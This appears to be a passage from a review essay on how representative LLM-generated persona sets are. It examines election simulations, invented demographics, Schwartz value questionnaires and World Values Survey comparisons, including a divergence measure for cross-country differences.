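Suppose 1 percent of 45-year-old American men with only a high-school diploma are miners, but in one coal town the figure is 30 percent. The dataset would make 1 percent of these men miners in every town, including the coal town and towns without mines. The national share of miners would be right and each record would be believable, but the dataset would have no towns where many people share a trade.

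The extended records also have fields for five personality traits, cultural background, hobbies and career goals, but none for values, religion or politics. These may well appear in the descriptions the language model writes, but nobody set how often each should occur.

*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) covers far more of the world, combining 177 countries and 599 sub-regions with 575 occupations. Three open-weight models wrote 743,010 profiles, an average of about 4,200 per country. A fourth model screened the profiles for coherence, realism and stereotypes, and about 95 percent passed.

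Doan and colleagues also made occupation independent of place, but they did so on purpose. In their early profiles, the Swiss were mostly watchmakers and software engineers, while Eastern Europeans and Asians tended to be farmers. Drawing occupation separately from place removed the stereotype along with some real differences. Most workers in Burundi farm and very few in Britain do, yet the profiles for the two countries now have about the same mix of jobs.

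The purpose of PersonaFactory is to vary how simulated users write. Its profiles specify typing errors, emoji, switching between languages and attitude to AI, which is the closest they come to a value. The models then rewrite users' messages from existing conversations in a persona's style while keeping the request the same. A question about taking a job abroad would still be that question, perhaps in lower case or with a Thai phrase in it. The 1.24 million resulting conversations span 85 languages, but what the users want comes from the original conversations. (The generators of Paglieri and colleagues, by contrast, aim directly at a wide range of questionnaire answers.)

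### When the model writes more of the persona

Li and colleagues measured what happens to simulated opinion as a model fills in more of each description. They drew 1,000 people for every US state from census data that already combines age, sex and race, then had models extend them, partly with a template method from PERSONA, a dataset of preference pairs. This gave four levels:

| Level | What the model writes |
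|---|---|
| Meta | Nothing: age, sex, race and state come from the census |
| Objective | Income, education, occupation and similar facts, chosen from fixed categories |
| Subjective | Also political affiliation, leisure preferences and other open-ended traits |
| Descriptive | A free-form description, starting from the census facts |

Six open-weight models generated roughly a million personas in total. Models then answered multiple-choice questions as each persona, beginning with how that persona would vote in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections.

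The meta personas came closest to the real results. As the models wrote more, the simulated electorate moved steadily towards the Democrats. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the descriptive personas and voted as them, the Democrats won every state in the 2024 simulation. The 2016 and 2020 simulations also shifted towards the Democrats, even though the models' training data presumably included those results.

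The bias remained when Li and colleagues had each model vote as personas that other models had written, so it isn't limited to models reading their own writing. Its direction is less consistent across models, since one further model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right.

Li and colleagues next used 500 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions with the answers of real Americans, on 15 topics including race, gender and science. They also wrote 20 questions of their own. As the descriptions became more detailed, personas increasingly chose an expensive green car over a cheap ordinary one, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Nobody had asked people these 20 questions, so the answers show that the descriptions changed the simulated preferences, but not whether the added detail made them less accurate. Across their experiments,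 Li and colleagues report a substantial bias that model-written content amplifies.

The personas' language may explain part of the drift. Their tone became more positive as the models wrote more, and the descriptive ones were full of words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" but rarely mentioned hardship. Li and colleagues think such cheerful, emotional descriptions push the answers in one direction, particularly on social issues. This is plausible, but testing it directly would mean adding illness, debt or loneliness to the same personas and repeating the questions.

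In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, Li and Yao (2026) repeated part of the election experiment with a newer model and the same published personas. GPT-4.1 predicted the right winner in eight of nine states with meta personas. With objective personas it was right in five, and the Democratic share was higher in all nine. Objective personas have no political fields, so seemingly neutral facts such as income and occupation were enough to cause the shift. The model that added these facts may have made too many personas graduates or professionals, though Li and Yao did not check this.

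Looking only at which candidate won each state also makes the meta personas seem more accurate than they were. With GPT-4.1, 98.2 percent of Californian personas voted for Kamala Harris and none for Donald Trump, when the real shares were 58.7 and 38.5 percent. Every Black persona voted for Harris, compared with 83 percent of actual Black voters. The simulated votes exaggerated these groups' preference for Harris even though the personas' demographics came straight from the census.

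### The demographics that models invent

If a developer doesn't specify demographics at all, the model has to make them up. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five models from 2024 nothing except 826 completed personality questionnaires, and asked them to describe the person behind each. The models had to state the person's age, gender, race, religion, politics and so on. Averaged over ten runs, the invented populations looked like this:

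| Model | Women | White | Conservative | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 99% | 0.1% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 89% | 0% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 99% | 43% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 33% | 23% |

None of the models produced a Muslim or Jewish persona. The average age was between 28 and 32, and nearly all the personas lived in a large American city and worked in a field such as technology, finance or design.

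A personality questionnaire doesn't reveal anyone's race or religion, so there was no correct set of percentages to match. GPT-4o had also simulated the 826 questionnaires in an earlier study, so no real people filled them in. Depending on the model, the same questionnaires led to personas that were anywhere from 0 to 91 percent women, while repeated runs of one model differed by only a few points. The demographics must therefore have come mostly from each model's tendencies.

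The personas nevertheless kept their original personalities. When GPT-4o's personas took the questionnaire again, they averaged 3.06 out of 6 on neuroticism, compared with 3.08 in the original answers. A set of personas can therefore match its target closely on personality even when 99 percent of them are white.

Amidei and colleagues then changed the answers to give everyone the highest score on psychoticism, a scale associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29 to 89 percent with GPT-4o and from 3 to 97 percent with Claude. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking the trait to gender identity or sexual orientation, and worry that the models are reproducing a harmful stereotype. A developer who only wanted more varied personalities could add this association to a dataset without noticing.

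### Longer descriptions and the range of opinions

Even if model-written detail distorts the proportions, it could still improve support coverage by bringing out a wider range of opinions. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) tested this with 20 imaginary people, each described at four lengths. The shortest description was one sentence giving an occupation. The next added name, age, race, gender and location. The third, of about 60 words, included education, income, religion and politics, and the last was a life story of about 150 words. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users, with and without these personas.

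Yao had another model break the answers into single opinions, then measured the average distance between the opinions' embeddings. This removes much of the variation in format, although embeddings can still place opposite opinions close together.

On most models, the one-sentence occupation accounted for most of the gain. Adding basic demographics reduced the variety of opinions on three of the seven models, and the 60-word version barely differed from the one before it. The life story helped a little. Going from no persona to the longest one increased the average distance by 13.6 percent when each persona gave one independent answer. Demographics may have had a weak effect because they bring out stereotypes, or because the model favors answers that fit every stated trait.

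Adding personas widened the range of opinions more than adding detail to each persona did. When Yao split the 20 personas at random into four groups of five, between 59 and 82 percent of the kinds of opinion in one group had no close match in another. Some of this is chance, since about 30 percent also had no match between two random halves of the answers given without personas. The remaining difference suggests that many short personas cover more opinions than a few long ones. Yao's questions were all in English and the personas' categories were American, so the result may not hold for other languages or countries. It also concerns only the range of opinions, so a set of personas chosen this way could express those opinions in any proportions.

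### Six public sets against a million questionnaires

Hu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of public persona sets with people. They took 5,000 personas from each of six sets, including Persona Hub and Nemotron-Personas, and had three models answer a 50-question personality test as each persona. They compared the answers with those of 1,015,341 people from 223 countries and regions who had taken the same test online, using four measures of distance between the two distributions. The personality column below averages all four measures over the three models, so its numbers are useful for comparing sets but have no natural unit.

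They also compared the sets with World Values Survey (WVS) respondents from East Asia (seven countries and territories), North America (three) and Western Europe (three). The WVS columns give the average Wasserstein distance per question, which by their formula is how many steps along the answer scale a typical answer would have to move.

| Personas | Personality | WVS, North America | WVS, East Asia | WVS, Western Europe |
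|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | – | – | – |
| Tulu-3-Persona | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Persona Hub | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| AlignX | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Google Synthetic | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Bavard | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o's own | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Hu and colleagues, unselected | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
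| Hu and colleagues, reselected | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

For the WVS columns of the last row, a model also rewrote the personas to fit each region.

On personality, any persona set is far better than none. Without personas, the models kept giving much the same answers. Their distance from people was 0.92 with some randomness in their choices and 1.15 when they always chose the most likely answer. The public sets cut the distance by about half. Using a better model also helped. With Nemotron personas, GPT-5.5 came about 16 percent closer to people than Qwen2.5-72B did, but most of the gap remained.

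The public sets did worse on how traits combine. Hu and colleagues used four questionnaires to compare the correlations between traits in each set with those among people. The average error ranged from 0.44 for Bavard to 0.87 for Nemotron-Personas. Correlations run only from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.87 is enough to make two unrelated traits appear strongly correlated, either positively or negatively.

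The WVS results are much less encouraging. The distances for the public sets all lie between 0.81 and 0.95, so the choice of set makes little difference. A good match on personality also doesn't predict a good match on values. Persona Hub is fifth of the six on personality but has the smallest WVS distance in North America and East Asia. Hu and colleagues give no WVS figure for models without personas, so it isn't clear how much the personas help. They also don't give the distance between two halves of the human sample, which would show how small the distance could get.

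### What reselection adds

Hu and colleagues produced the reselected personas in the last row by correcting their own pool in two stages. The first stage discards the 30 percent of personas whose answers are most over-represented compared with people's. The second uses optimal transport, which matches personas to people so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. All personas count equally in the matching, as do all people. A persona's chance of selection then falls exponentially with its average distance from the people matched to it.

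The second stage pairs every person with personas, including people who resemble none of them. Those people are paired with distant personas, which then become less likely to be chosen, so the people whom the pool covers worst may end up with even fewer personas to represent them. On average, the stage still improves the match. In the tests with Qwen2.5-72B, the average distance per trait fell from 0.222 to 0.183 after the first stage and to 0.162 after the second.

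On the personality test it was fitted to, reselection reduced the distance to people by 29 percent compared with a random selection of the same size. It reduced the distance by about 5 percent on three questionnaires not used in the fitting, which covered grit, concern for future consequences and traits typical of firstborn children. On those three, the unselected pool was already 29 percent closer to people than the best public set, so starting from what real people had posted online helped much more on these questionnaires than choosing among the resulting personas.

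Hu and colleagues also applied reselection to three of the public sets and compared them with the WVS again, using a measure that accounts for both average answers and how answers vary together. The distance fell by 4 to 10 percent, with the largest reduction for Nemotron-Personas in East Asia. So adjusting personality also improves the match on values, but only weakly.

For their own WVS test, they also had a model rewrite suitable personas for each region, which brought the distance per question 2 to 7 percent below that of the unselected pool. But in their example prompts, they asked for a German with "typical views" on family life, an American with "mainstream perspectives" and a Hong Kong resident who is representative of the general population. A thousand typical Germans would have an average close to the real one but would disagree with each other far too little, since most of the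 variation in values lies within countries, as the variance figures for countries show.

The human reference has its own bias because it consists of people who chose to take an online personality test in English. Fitting personas to a million of these test-takers makes the persona set more like them, and they are not a representative sample of any country.

### From matched demographics to matched values

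Persona developers often match demographics because official statistics provide them, in the hope that values will follow. The share of a population that holds a value is

share holding the value = Σ (size of group) × (share of group holding it)

Matching personas to census demographics corrects the sizes of the groups, but it can't correct how the model answers for each group.

Suppose 35 percent of a population are graduates, and tradition matters a great deal to 30 percent of graduates and 50 percent of everyone else. The true figure for the whole population is 0.35 × 30 + 0.65 × 50, or 43 percent. A persona set with 80 percent graduates would give 34 percent if the model's answers were accurate for each group. A set with the correct share of graduates would give 23 percent if the model understated the importance of tradition by 20 points in both groups. In this invented example, the set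 with the correct demographics gives the less accurate estimate.

Similarly, the Californian personas had the right mix of ages, sexes and races, but GPT-4.1 still got the vote wrong by 40 points. One likely cause is that the model had to name a single candidate for each persona. If 60 percent of people who fit a description vote for Harris, a model that always picks the most likely candidate will predict that all of them do. In the same way, it would assign a value held by most members of a group to every member.

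Demographics are also less informative about individuals than users of the practice assume. Li and Yao tried to predict the 2024 votes of 2,882 real Americans from ten facts about each, such as income, race, education and sexual orientation. A simple statistical method was right 65 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 61 percent. Always guessing Harris would have been right for 53 percent of the sample.

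Facts about people's attitudes can be much more informative. In a second test, GPT-4.1 predicted whether each of 100 survey respondents thought that modern medical treatments are worth their cost, a question that divides Americans almost equally. With 33 background facts about each person, it was right 59 percent of the time. When Li and Yao added 30 facts about the person's health habits and beliefs about healthcare, accuracy rose to 75 percent. The sample was small, but a 16-point gain is hard to explain by chance.

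Nemotron-Personas allows a more direct test of whether matching demographics is enough to match values, because its demographics match official figures, while GPT-4o's own personas are not based on such figures. On the personality test, the two were equally far from people, at 0.42. On the WVS questions in North America, Nemotron was further away, at 0.87 against 0.82. It did better on the measure that includes how answers vary together, with the smallest distance of the six public sets in that region. The comparison is not quite fair to Nemotron, since it represents only the United States, and Canadians and Mexicans together outnumber Americans in the North American sample. Even so, if matching demographics were enough, Nemotron should have had a clear lead over the personas GPT-4o made up.

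Demographic matching is still useful. Census-based personas gave the best election results in Li and colleagues' experiments, and Amidei and colleagues' study shows how badly a model can do without such a constraint. Matching prevents gross errors in who is represented, but their values still have to be measured separately.

Judging whether a persona set is representative requires knowing which population it is supposed to represent. Batzner and colleagues found that 43 percent of the studies they reviewed targeted an undifferentiated "general population", and only 35 percent discussed whether their personas were representative. About half mentioned no demographic traits in their main text. Their checklist for authors includes naming the target population, the traits included and the source of the data. NVIDIA meets much of this standard by naming its target population (US adults), its census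 sources and one of its independence assumptions. For preference data, authors would also need to state which values the personas hold, in what proportions, and whether those proportions came from a survey or from the model that wrote the descriptions.

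## Personas answering Schwartz's value questionnaires

Researchers can measure the values in a persona set directly, instead of inferring them from its demographics, by having a model answer a value questionnaire as each persona. In *Beyond words* (Chulvi, Ángel Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o answered Schwartz's value scale as 7,290 personas. The answers followed much of the pattern that Schwartz found among people, but a persona's cultural background made almost no difference to its answers. A persona set can reproduce that pattern and still be far less varied than people are, so the pattern and the variation need separate tests.

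### GPT-4o as 7,290 people

Symanto's *Beyond Words* describes the design. The account isn't independent, because Symanto sells psychological analysis of conversations and its *Can scaling synthetic personas fix AI bias?* refers to the study as the company's own research. Every persona had a gender, one of seven life stages, a level of education, an income, a cultural background and a rating from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five personality traits. None of these attributes specifies what the persona values. Besides Schwartz's scale, each persona answered a 24-item questionnaire about psychological needs such as autonomy. The whole exercise cost $120.

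According to Symanto, the personas reproduced seven of the nine compatibilities between values in Schwartz's theory but only seven of the twelve conflicts. People who rate one value highly tend to rate its opposite lower, but where a conflict is missing, the personas don't show this pattern. The missing conflicts involved social transformation and minority worldviews, and Symanto reports that the personas consistently under-represented such values. Chulvi and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards mainstream worldviews. Symanto doesn't name the values affected or say how large the shortfall was.

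Women and non-binary personas leaned disproportionately towards universalism and benevolence, a pattern Chulvi and colleagues call benevolent sexism. Whether this is a caricature depends on how large the same gap is among people, but Symanto doesn't report the size of the gap for either personas or people.

The weak effect of cultural background is partly realistic, since most variation in values lies within countries. But countries do differ. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* sorted Europeans by the Schwartz value that best fitted their priorities, and put 32 percent of Finns under universalism but only 2 percent of Lithuanians. A model whose answers hardly vary with cultural background would understate that difference.

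Chulvi and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o was just repeating published theory. They wrote a new 40-item scale that added two needs, excitement and transcendence (connection to something larger than oneself). The answers again formed clean groups, with a fit index of 0.998 out of 1, so repetition probably doesn't explain the results on needs. They did not run a similar check for values, and Schwartz's circle is in many textbooks. A nearly perfect fit could also be a warning sign, because people's answers to questionnaires are usually messier.

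None of these results test proportions, because the researchers set how many personas had each trait when they combined the traits. A surplus of young conservatives, for example, would reflect the design and not GPT-4o.

### Correlation and spread

If every persona's answers moved halfway towards the average of the whole set, the personas would differ from each other half as much, but the correlations between values would stay the same. The randomly generated respondents in the Lithuanian study had the opposite problem, with a realistic spread of answers but almost no correlations between them.

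Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) tested the correlations in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*. They used a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire that divides the circle into 19 narrower values, and had six models from 2023 and 2024 complete it 300 times under each of five prompts. They compared the models' answers with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

To compare the patterns, they turned each set of correlations into a map that places related values close together. On the human map, the values form Schwartz's circle. They then aligned each model's map with the human one as closely as possible and added up the squared distances between the two positions of each value. A total of 0 would be a perfect match.

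| What the model knew about the respondent | Mismatch, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| A short persona the model had written | 0.22–0.58 |
| One thing the person stands for | 0.10–0.23 |

Rozen and colleagues call the last prompt a value anchor. An anchor might be "obeying all rules and laws", and the model has to infer the person's other values. All six models did this well. Demographic descriptions worked well in some models and badly in others, which fits the partial success of Chulvi and colleagues' personas.

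When given no information about the respondent, the models gave nearly the same answers each time but rated items for the same value inconsistently. GPT-4 also ranked the 19 values in a strange order. It put obeying rules first, where people rank it 16th, and caring for loved ones 18th, where people rank it first.

### Why a value anchor produces the circle

In five of the six models, an anchored persona gave its highest rating to the anchor value and progressively lower ratings to values further around the circle. The ratings traced a wave. In an idealised version, with k for the height of the wave,

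rating of a value = average + k × cos(angle between the value and the anchor)

If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between any two values across the personas works out as

correlation = cos(angle between the two values)

The correlations don't depend on the height of the wave, so personas that differ enormously would give the same ones as personas that barely differ. With ten evenly spaced values, neighbours would correlate at 0.81 and opposites at −1, so the map would be a perfect circle. Yet this population contains only ten kinds of people, and the position of the anchor determines everything about each of them.

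So a good score on this test shows that the model consistently applies the order of the values around the circle. Without that consistency, a persona set would be full of implausible people. But the score provides almost no evidence about support coverage or density match.

Real people are also less orderly than this. Someone can love both novelty and religious custom, which a correlation of −1 between opposites would rule out. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models, answering as demographic personas, with Americans in the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions. The personas' attitudes were substantially more tightly connected than people's, so one of a persona's opinions predicted the others too well. The survey questions didn't measure Schwartz's values, but the formula above would produce the same error.

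### Mixing one-value personas into a population

Anyone who builds a population from value anchors also has to decide how many personas to give each value. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, tried five mixtures. They told seven open-weight models to imagine being a person who greatly values power, or another of Schwartz's ten values, and briefly described that value. The models answered the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire 100 times per prompt. They then used maps, as before, to compare the correlations in each mixture with those among people, with 100 as a perfect match.

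| Mixture | Average score |
|---|---|
| Each value gets 10 percent of the personas | 79.4 |
| Values get their human shares, leaving out people with no dominant value | 80.9 |
| Human shares, with the people with no dominant value divided equally among the ten values | 81.8 |
| Human shares, with the model's unprompted answers standing in for people with no dominant value | 82.8 |
| Values get more weight the better the model's answers for them match human correlations | 78.8 |

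Yehudai and colleagues conclude that human proportions help, and the averages do favour them. But for coverage, it matters more that the proportions have little effect on this score. The mixtures describe very different societies, yet their averages lie within four points of each other.

The human shares come from *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, which Yehudai and colleagues cite for the statement that up to 53 percent of people have no single dominant value. They give this group a weight of 53 percent in their mixtures, but that is the figure for Hungary in one round of the European Social Survey, among the highest of the 30 countries. Sweden's lowest figure is 18.7 percent, Israel's highest is 54 percent, and the overall share is about 30 percent. A mixture meant to represent Europeans should therefore have given this group a much smaller weight.

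Hungary also shows that a mixture can differ greatly from the real proportions without scoring much lower. Only 0.7 percent of Hungarians in that round had priorities that best fitted power. Equal shares would raise this to 10 percent, about 14 times the real share. Dividing the 53 percent equally among the ten values would raise it to 6 percent, still more than eight times the real share, yet that mixture had the second-highest average score.

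### People without a dominant value

"No dominant value" is also a loose description of the unclassified group. The original analysis compared each person's ratings with ten ideal profiles, one for each value. In the ideal profile for stimulation, for example, stimulation comes first, hedonism and self-direction share the next places, and conformity, tradition and security come last. The analysis left a person unclassified if their ratings correlated at less than 0.50 with every profile. Such a person may well have a clear favourite value but not rank the others in the expected order.

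One-value personas leave these people out almost by definition, because each persona's ratings decrease on both sides of its anchor value. None of them represents someone who puts stimulation first and tradition second. A model trained only on one-value personas would never learn what advice such a person prefers about a job abroad, for example whether they would take it but insist on returning for every religious holiday.

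Even people who pass the test may not be much like one-value personas. Passing requires a correlation of only 0.50 with at least one of ten profiles, and ten random scores would reach that about a third of the time. In Hungary, 47 percent of people passed, which isn't far above that rate. But the survey measured most values with only two questions each, so some of the disorder among unclassified people must be measurement error. The true share of people who don't fit the circle could therefore be higher or lower than the published one.

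Using the model's unprompted answers for the unclassified group gave the best average score, but those answers represent the group poorly. Rozen and colleagues found that unprompted models' answers barely vary between runs, so the mixture replaces the most irregular people in the population with near-copies of one respondent. If that respondent gave the average answer to every question, making it 53 percent of the mixture would cut the variance of every value by 53 percent without changing the correlations or the score.

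A better persona would specify all ten values. Yehudai and colleagues came close to this by giving models a completed questionnaire instead of a value description, although a value-prompted model had filled it in. They then measured how closely the links between the personas' values and behaviour, such as helping others or giving to charity, matched those found in people. The average correlation with the human pattern fell from 0.59 with value descriptions to 0.42 with completed questionnaires. Results varied widely by model, with GPT-OSS-120B rising slightly from 0.66 to 0.68 and Qwen3-235B dropping from 0.56 to 0.17. Some models can evidently infer a person's priorities from 40 ratings, so a developer could give them irregular profiles too, but would have to test each model first.

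### Where models fall among five human types

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, looked directly at the spread of values. They started with about 95,000 respondents from wave 7 of the World Values Survey. That wave doesn't include Schwartz's questionnaire, so they scored respondents on his ten values by marking each of 242 survey questions as counting for, against or not at all towards each value. They then clustered the respondents into five types.

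They put the same questions to 106 models. Each model answered every question in 625 imagined situations that varied in economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. The researchers list the nearest human type for 22 of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6:

| Type | Share of people | Models nearest to it |
|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | 0 |
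| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | 6 |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | 6 |
| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | 0 |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | 10 |

The two types with no models near them account for about half of the people surveyed. The type with the most models, which combines very high stimulation, power and self-direction, is the rarest among people. Calling a model "near" a type overstates the similarity, because most models were further from every country than the two most different countries are from each other. Nearly 92 percent of the gap between models and countries came from the models' average position, and the rest from the size and shape of their spread. For 11 of the 21 models, answers varied less across all 625 situations than they do among people in any single country.

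The names of the types deserve little weight. Zhang and colleagues describe the Curious Idealist as high in stimulation and self-direction, but their table lists power, universalism and conformity as its top three values. The Quiet Conformist scores low on all ten values, which could reflect a response style rather than a set of priorities. Schwartz's centring would have removed that effect. A quarter of the human population may therefore belong to a type that exists only because some people choose lower numbers.

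The comparison of spread probably also exaggerates how uniform the models are. For each question, Zhang and colleagues averaged over all the answers a model might give, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using a single answer. This removes random variation from the models' scores, while the human scores still include careless and impulsive answers. The problem doesn't affect the difference in average position, which accounts for most of the gap.

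These models were given different situations, not personas, so the results describe the starting point that a persona prompt has to move a model away from. How far it can move may depend on the value. The situations easily shifted power, stimulation and hedonism but hardly affected universalism and benevolence. In a separate test with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, neither prompts nor fine-tuning shifted tradition enough to reach a threshold based on typical differences between countries. If larger models are as hard to shift, a model could be given a persona with strong traditional values and still not answer that way. This would seriously limit coverage, because universalism and tradition are among the values on which European countries differ most visibly.

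### Whether the questionnaires measure anything in a model

All of this evidence comes from questionnaires, but preference data consists of responses to users. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested whether eight open-weight models' questionnaire answers agree with their responses to users.

They used Value Portrait, a dataset with 104 real requests to chatbots and advice forums and five possible responses to each. In the original research, 681 people had rated how close each response was to their own thinking and had also filled in a Schwartz questionnaire. If people who scored high on security tended to identify with a response (a correlation of at least 0.30), the response received a security tag. Song and colleagues then calculated how likely each model was to produce each response, and scored each value by

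score of a value = average of log P(response | request), over the responses tagged with that value

Value rankings based on what a model would write differed from those based on its questionnaire answers. Two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire agreed well, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, but the ranking from written responses correlated with them at only 0.31 and 0.28. In all eight models, power ranked higher in written responses than on the 40-item questionnaire, and hedonism ranked lower.

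In Song and colleagues' human data, people's questionnaire scores predicted which responses they identified with, including for people whose data was not used in the tagging. Rating a portrait and advising a stranger therefore seem to measure something in common in people, so some agreement was to be expected from the models as well.

Their explanation is that the questionnaires are too transparent. An item such as "It is important to him to live in secure surroundings" contains the name of the value it measures, so a model can recognise the topic and answer all the security items alike. When Song and colleagues reworded the items to make the values less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent. In written responses, consistency between items for the same value disappeared.

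Each value's average score in the written responses comes from a different set of requests, and the scoring doesn't correct for how predictable the responses to each request are. A value that mostly appears in short, conventional responses will score high even if the model has no preference for it. Correcting for length changed some of the figures but left the gap between the two methods, and it wouldn't remove the effect of conventional wording. The low correlations are therefore good evidence that questionnaire rankings don't carry over to written responses, but weaker evidence about which values the models favour when they write.

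When Song and colleagues gave the models demographic descriptions, the questionnaire answers shifted in ways consistent with real differences between groups, but the likelihoods of the written responses did not. The weakness in comparing different values matters less for this finding because each likelihood comes from the same model with the same description. A model playing the retired nurse in Manila might rate tradition as "very much like me" and still give the user with the job offer the same advice as every other persona. A developer who validated the personas only with a questionnaire would not notice that their advice was the same.

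By contrast, the value-prompted models in *Teaching Values to Machines* reproduced many of the human links between values and behaviour. In the mixture that used unprompted answers, the correlation with the human pattern averaged 0.78 for a game about sharing money, 0.73 for everyday behaviour, 0.45 for choosing charities and 0.39 for helpfulness. But the models only reported what they would do, on rating scales much like those for the values, and many of the items are just as transparent. The human pattern for the money game also comes from only 46 Israeli business students. Yehudai and colleagues stated the persona's main value in the prompt, whereas Song and colleagues gave demographics and left the model to infer the values. An explicit value might have more influence on what a model writes, and Value Portrait would be a suitable way to test this.

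Transparency may also affect the values that models put into writing. In a 2026 study of story morals, one annotating model found no Schwartz value in 35.9 percent of the morals written by people but in only 2.6 percent of those written by models. People seem to write many morals that fall outside Schwartz's scheme, perhaps that appearances deceive or that luck runs out, while models seem to write very few. The annotator may also find values more easily in text that resembles its own, so human annotators would need to label the same morals to show how much of the gap is real. If most of the gap is real, model-written descriptions of what people care about will fit Schwartz's ten values better than people's own descriptions do, and a coverage check based on those values would miss whatever the models left out.

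## Simulated national samples and the World Values Survey

Comparisons with the World Values Survey (WVS) can show whether simulated Kenyans and simulated Germans disagree as much as real ones do. In the most direct test, personas with only a country label made the differences between countries too large, while richly detailed personas made them too small. In other tests, simulated people from the same country agreed with each other too much, especially outside the West.

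### Measuring the differences between countries

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, introduced a measure of the same name (CDP). For each question, they average the countries' answer shares, counting every country equally. They then take the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each country's shares and that average, and average the results over all countries and questions. Doing this once for the synthetic data and once for people gives

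CDP = synthetic divergence / human divergence

A CDP of 100 percent means that the simulated samples differ between countries as much as the human samples do. Lower values mean that the simulation understates these differences (flattening), and higher values mean that it exaggerates them (caricature).

Suppose 60 percent of people answer yes to a question in country X and 40 percent in country Y. Four synthetic datasets might compare with them as follows:

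| | Yes in X | Yes in Y | Divergence from real answers, per country | CDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 0 | 100% |
| No difference | 50% | 50% | 0.007 | 0% |
| Exaggerated | 80% | 20% | 0.035 | about 1,000% |
| Swapped | 40% | 60% | 0.029 | 100% |
| Everyone gives the country's most common answer | 100% | 0% | 0.24 | about 4,300% |

The dataset with no difference between the two countries is still very close to the real answers by the usual measure. The swapped dataset gets a perfect CDP even though it has the countries the wrong way round, because CDP measures only the size of the differences, not their direction.

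CDP also makes errors look bigger than they are. In the exaggerated dataset, the gap between the countries is three times its real size, but CDP is ten times too high because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap. When Chae and colleagues shrank every country's deviation from the average in the human WVS data by 40 percent, CDP fell to 34 percent, and when they enlarged the deviations by half, it rose to 254 percent. A CDP of 25 percent therefore corresponds to gaps of about half their real size.

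### Country labels, short personas and detailed ones

For the main experiment, Chae and colleagues used six WVS questions that serve as indicators for the Inglehart–Welzel map. They cover respect for authority, happiness, trust, abortion, signing petitions and national pride. Four open-weight models, ranging from 4 to 27 billion parameters, simulated respondents from Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. Each model simulated 300 respondents per country for each of three kinds of persona.

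The simplest kind was a country label, which told the model to be an average person born and living in that country. For the second kind, the researchers took one-line personas from Persona Hub, assigned them to a country and had a model expand each into a short profile with a name, age, birthplace and personality. The third kind imitated DeepPersona, a method for writing detailed personas. It filled in about thirty fields, including occupation, income, core values, religion and political leaning.

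They repeated the experiment with a 50-question personality test in Argentina, Australia and India. Each range below runs from the lowest to the highest of the four models:

| Persona | CDP, WVS | CDP, personality test |
|---|---|---|
| Country label only | 184–461% | 265–501% |
| Persona Hub-style | 44–99% | 48–81% |
| Detailed | 14–28% | 31–59% |

If all the differences changed by the same factor, the WVS figures would mean that country labels made the gaps between countries 1.4 to 2.1 times their real size, while detailed personas shrank them to roughly 40 to 50 percent of their real size.

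Some of the difference that remains with detailed personas is probably sampling noise. The noise matters most on the personality test, where real countries differ little. With the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, the detailed personas had a divergence of 0.0015 on that test. When Chae and colleagues resampled the respondents at random, the extra sampling noise alone added about 0.0012. Most of the 31 percent that this model appeared to preserve may therefore be noise.

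The way the detailed personas were built explains at least part of the flattening. Chae and colleagues drew the entries for every country from the same lists, so the Kenyan personas had on average the same religions, incomes and politics as the German ones. The two groups differed only in the country's name, which was one of thirty fields. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this. The result therefore doesn't show that detail itself causes flattening, and a developer who fitted the fields to each country might get a very different CDP. The Persona Hub-style personas probably did better because the model could add local details when it expanded them.

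The caricature probably comes from the lack of variety within each country. All 300 simulated Kenyans were told to be an average person, so most might give the same answer, just as nearly all the simulated Californians voted for Harris. This would push two countries far apart when their most common answers differ, as in the last row of the invented example, and make them look identical when they share the same most common answer.

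### Why ordinary accuracy measures miss flattening

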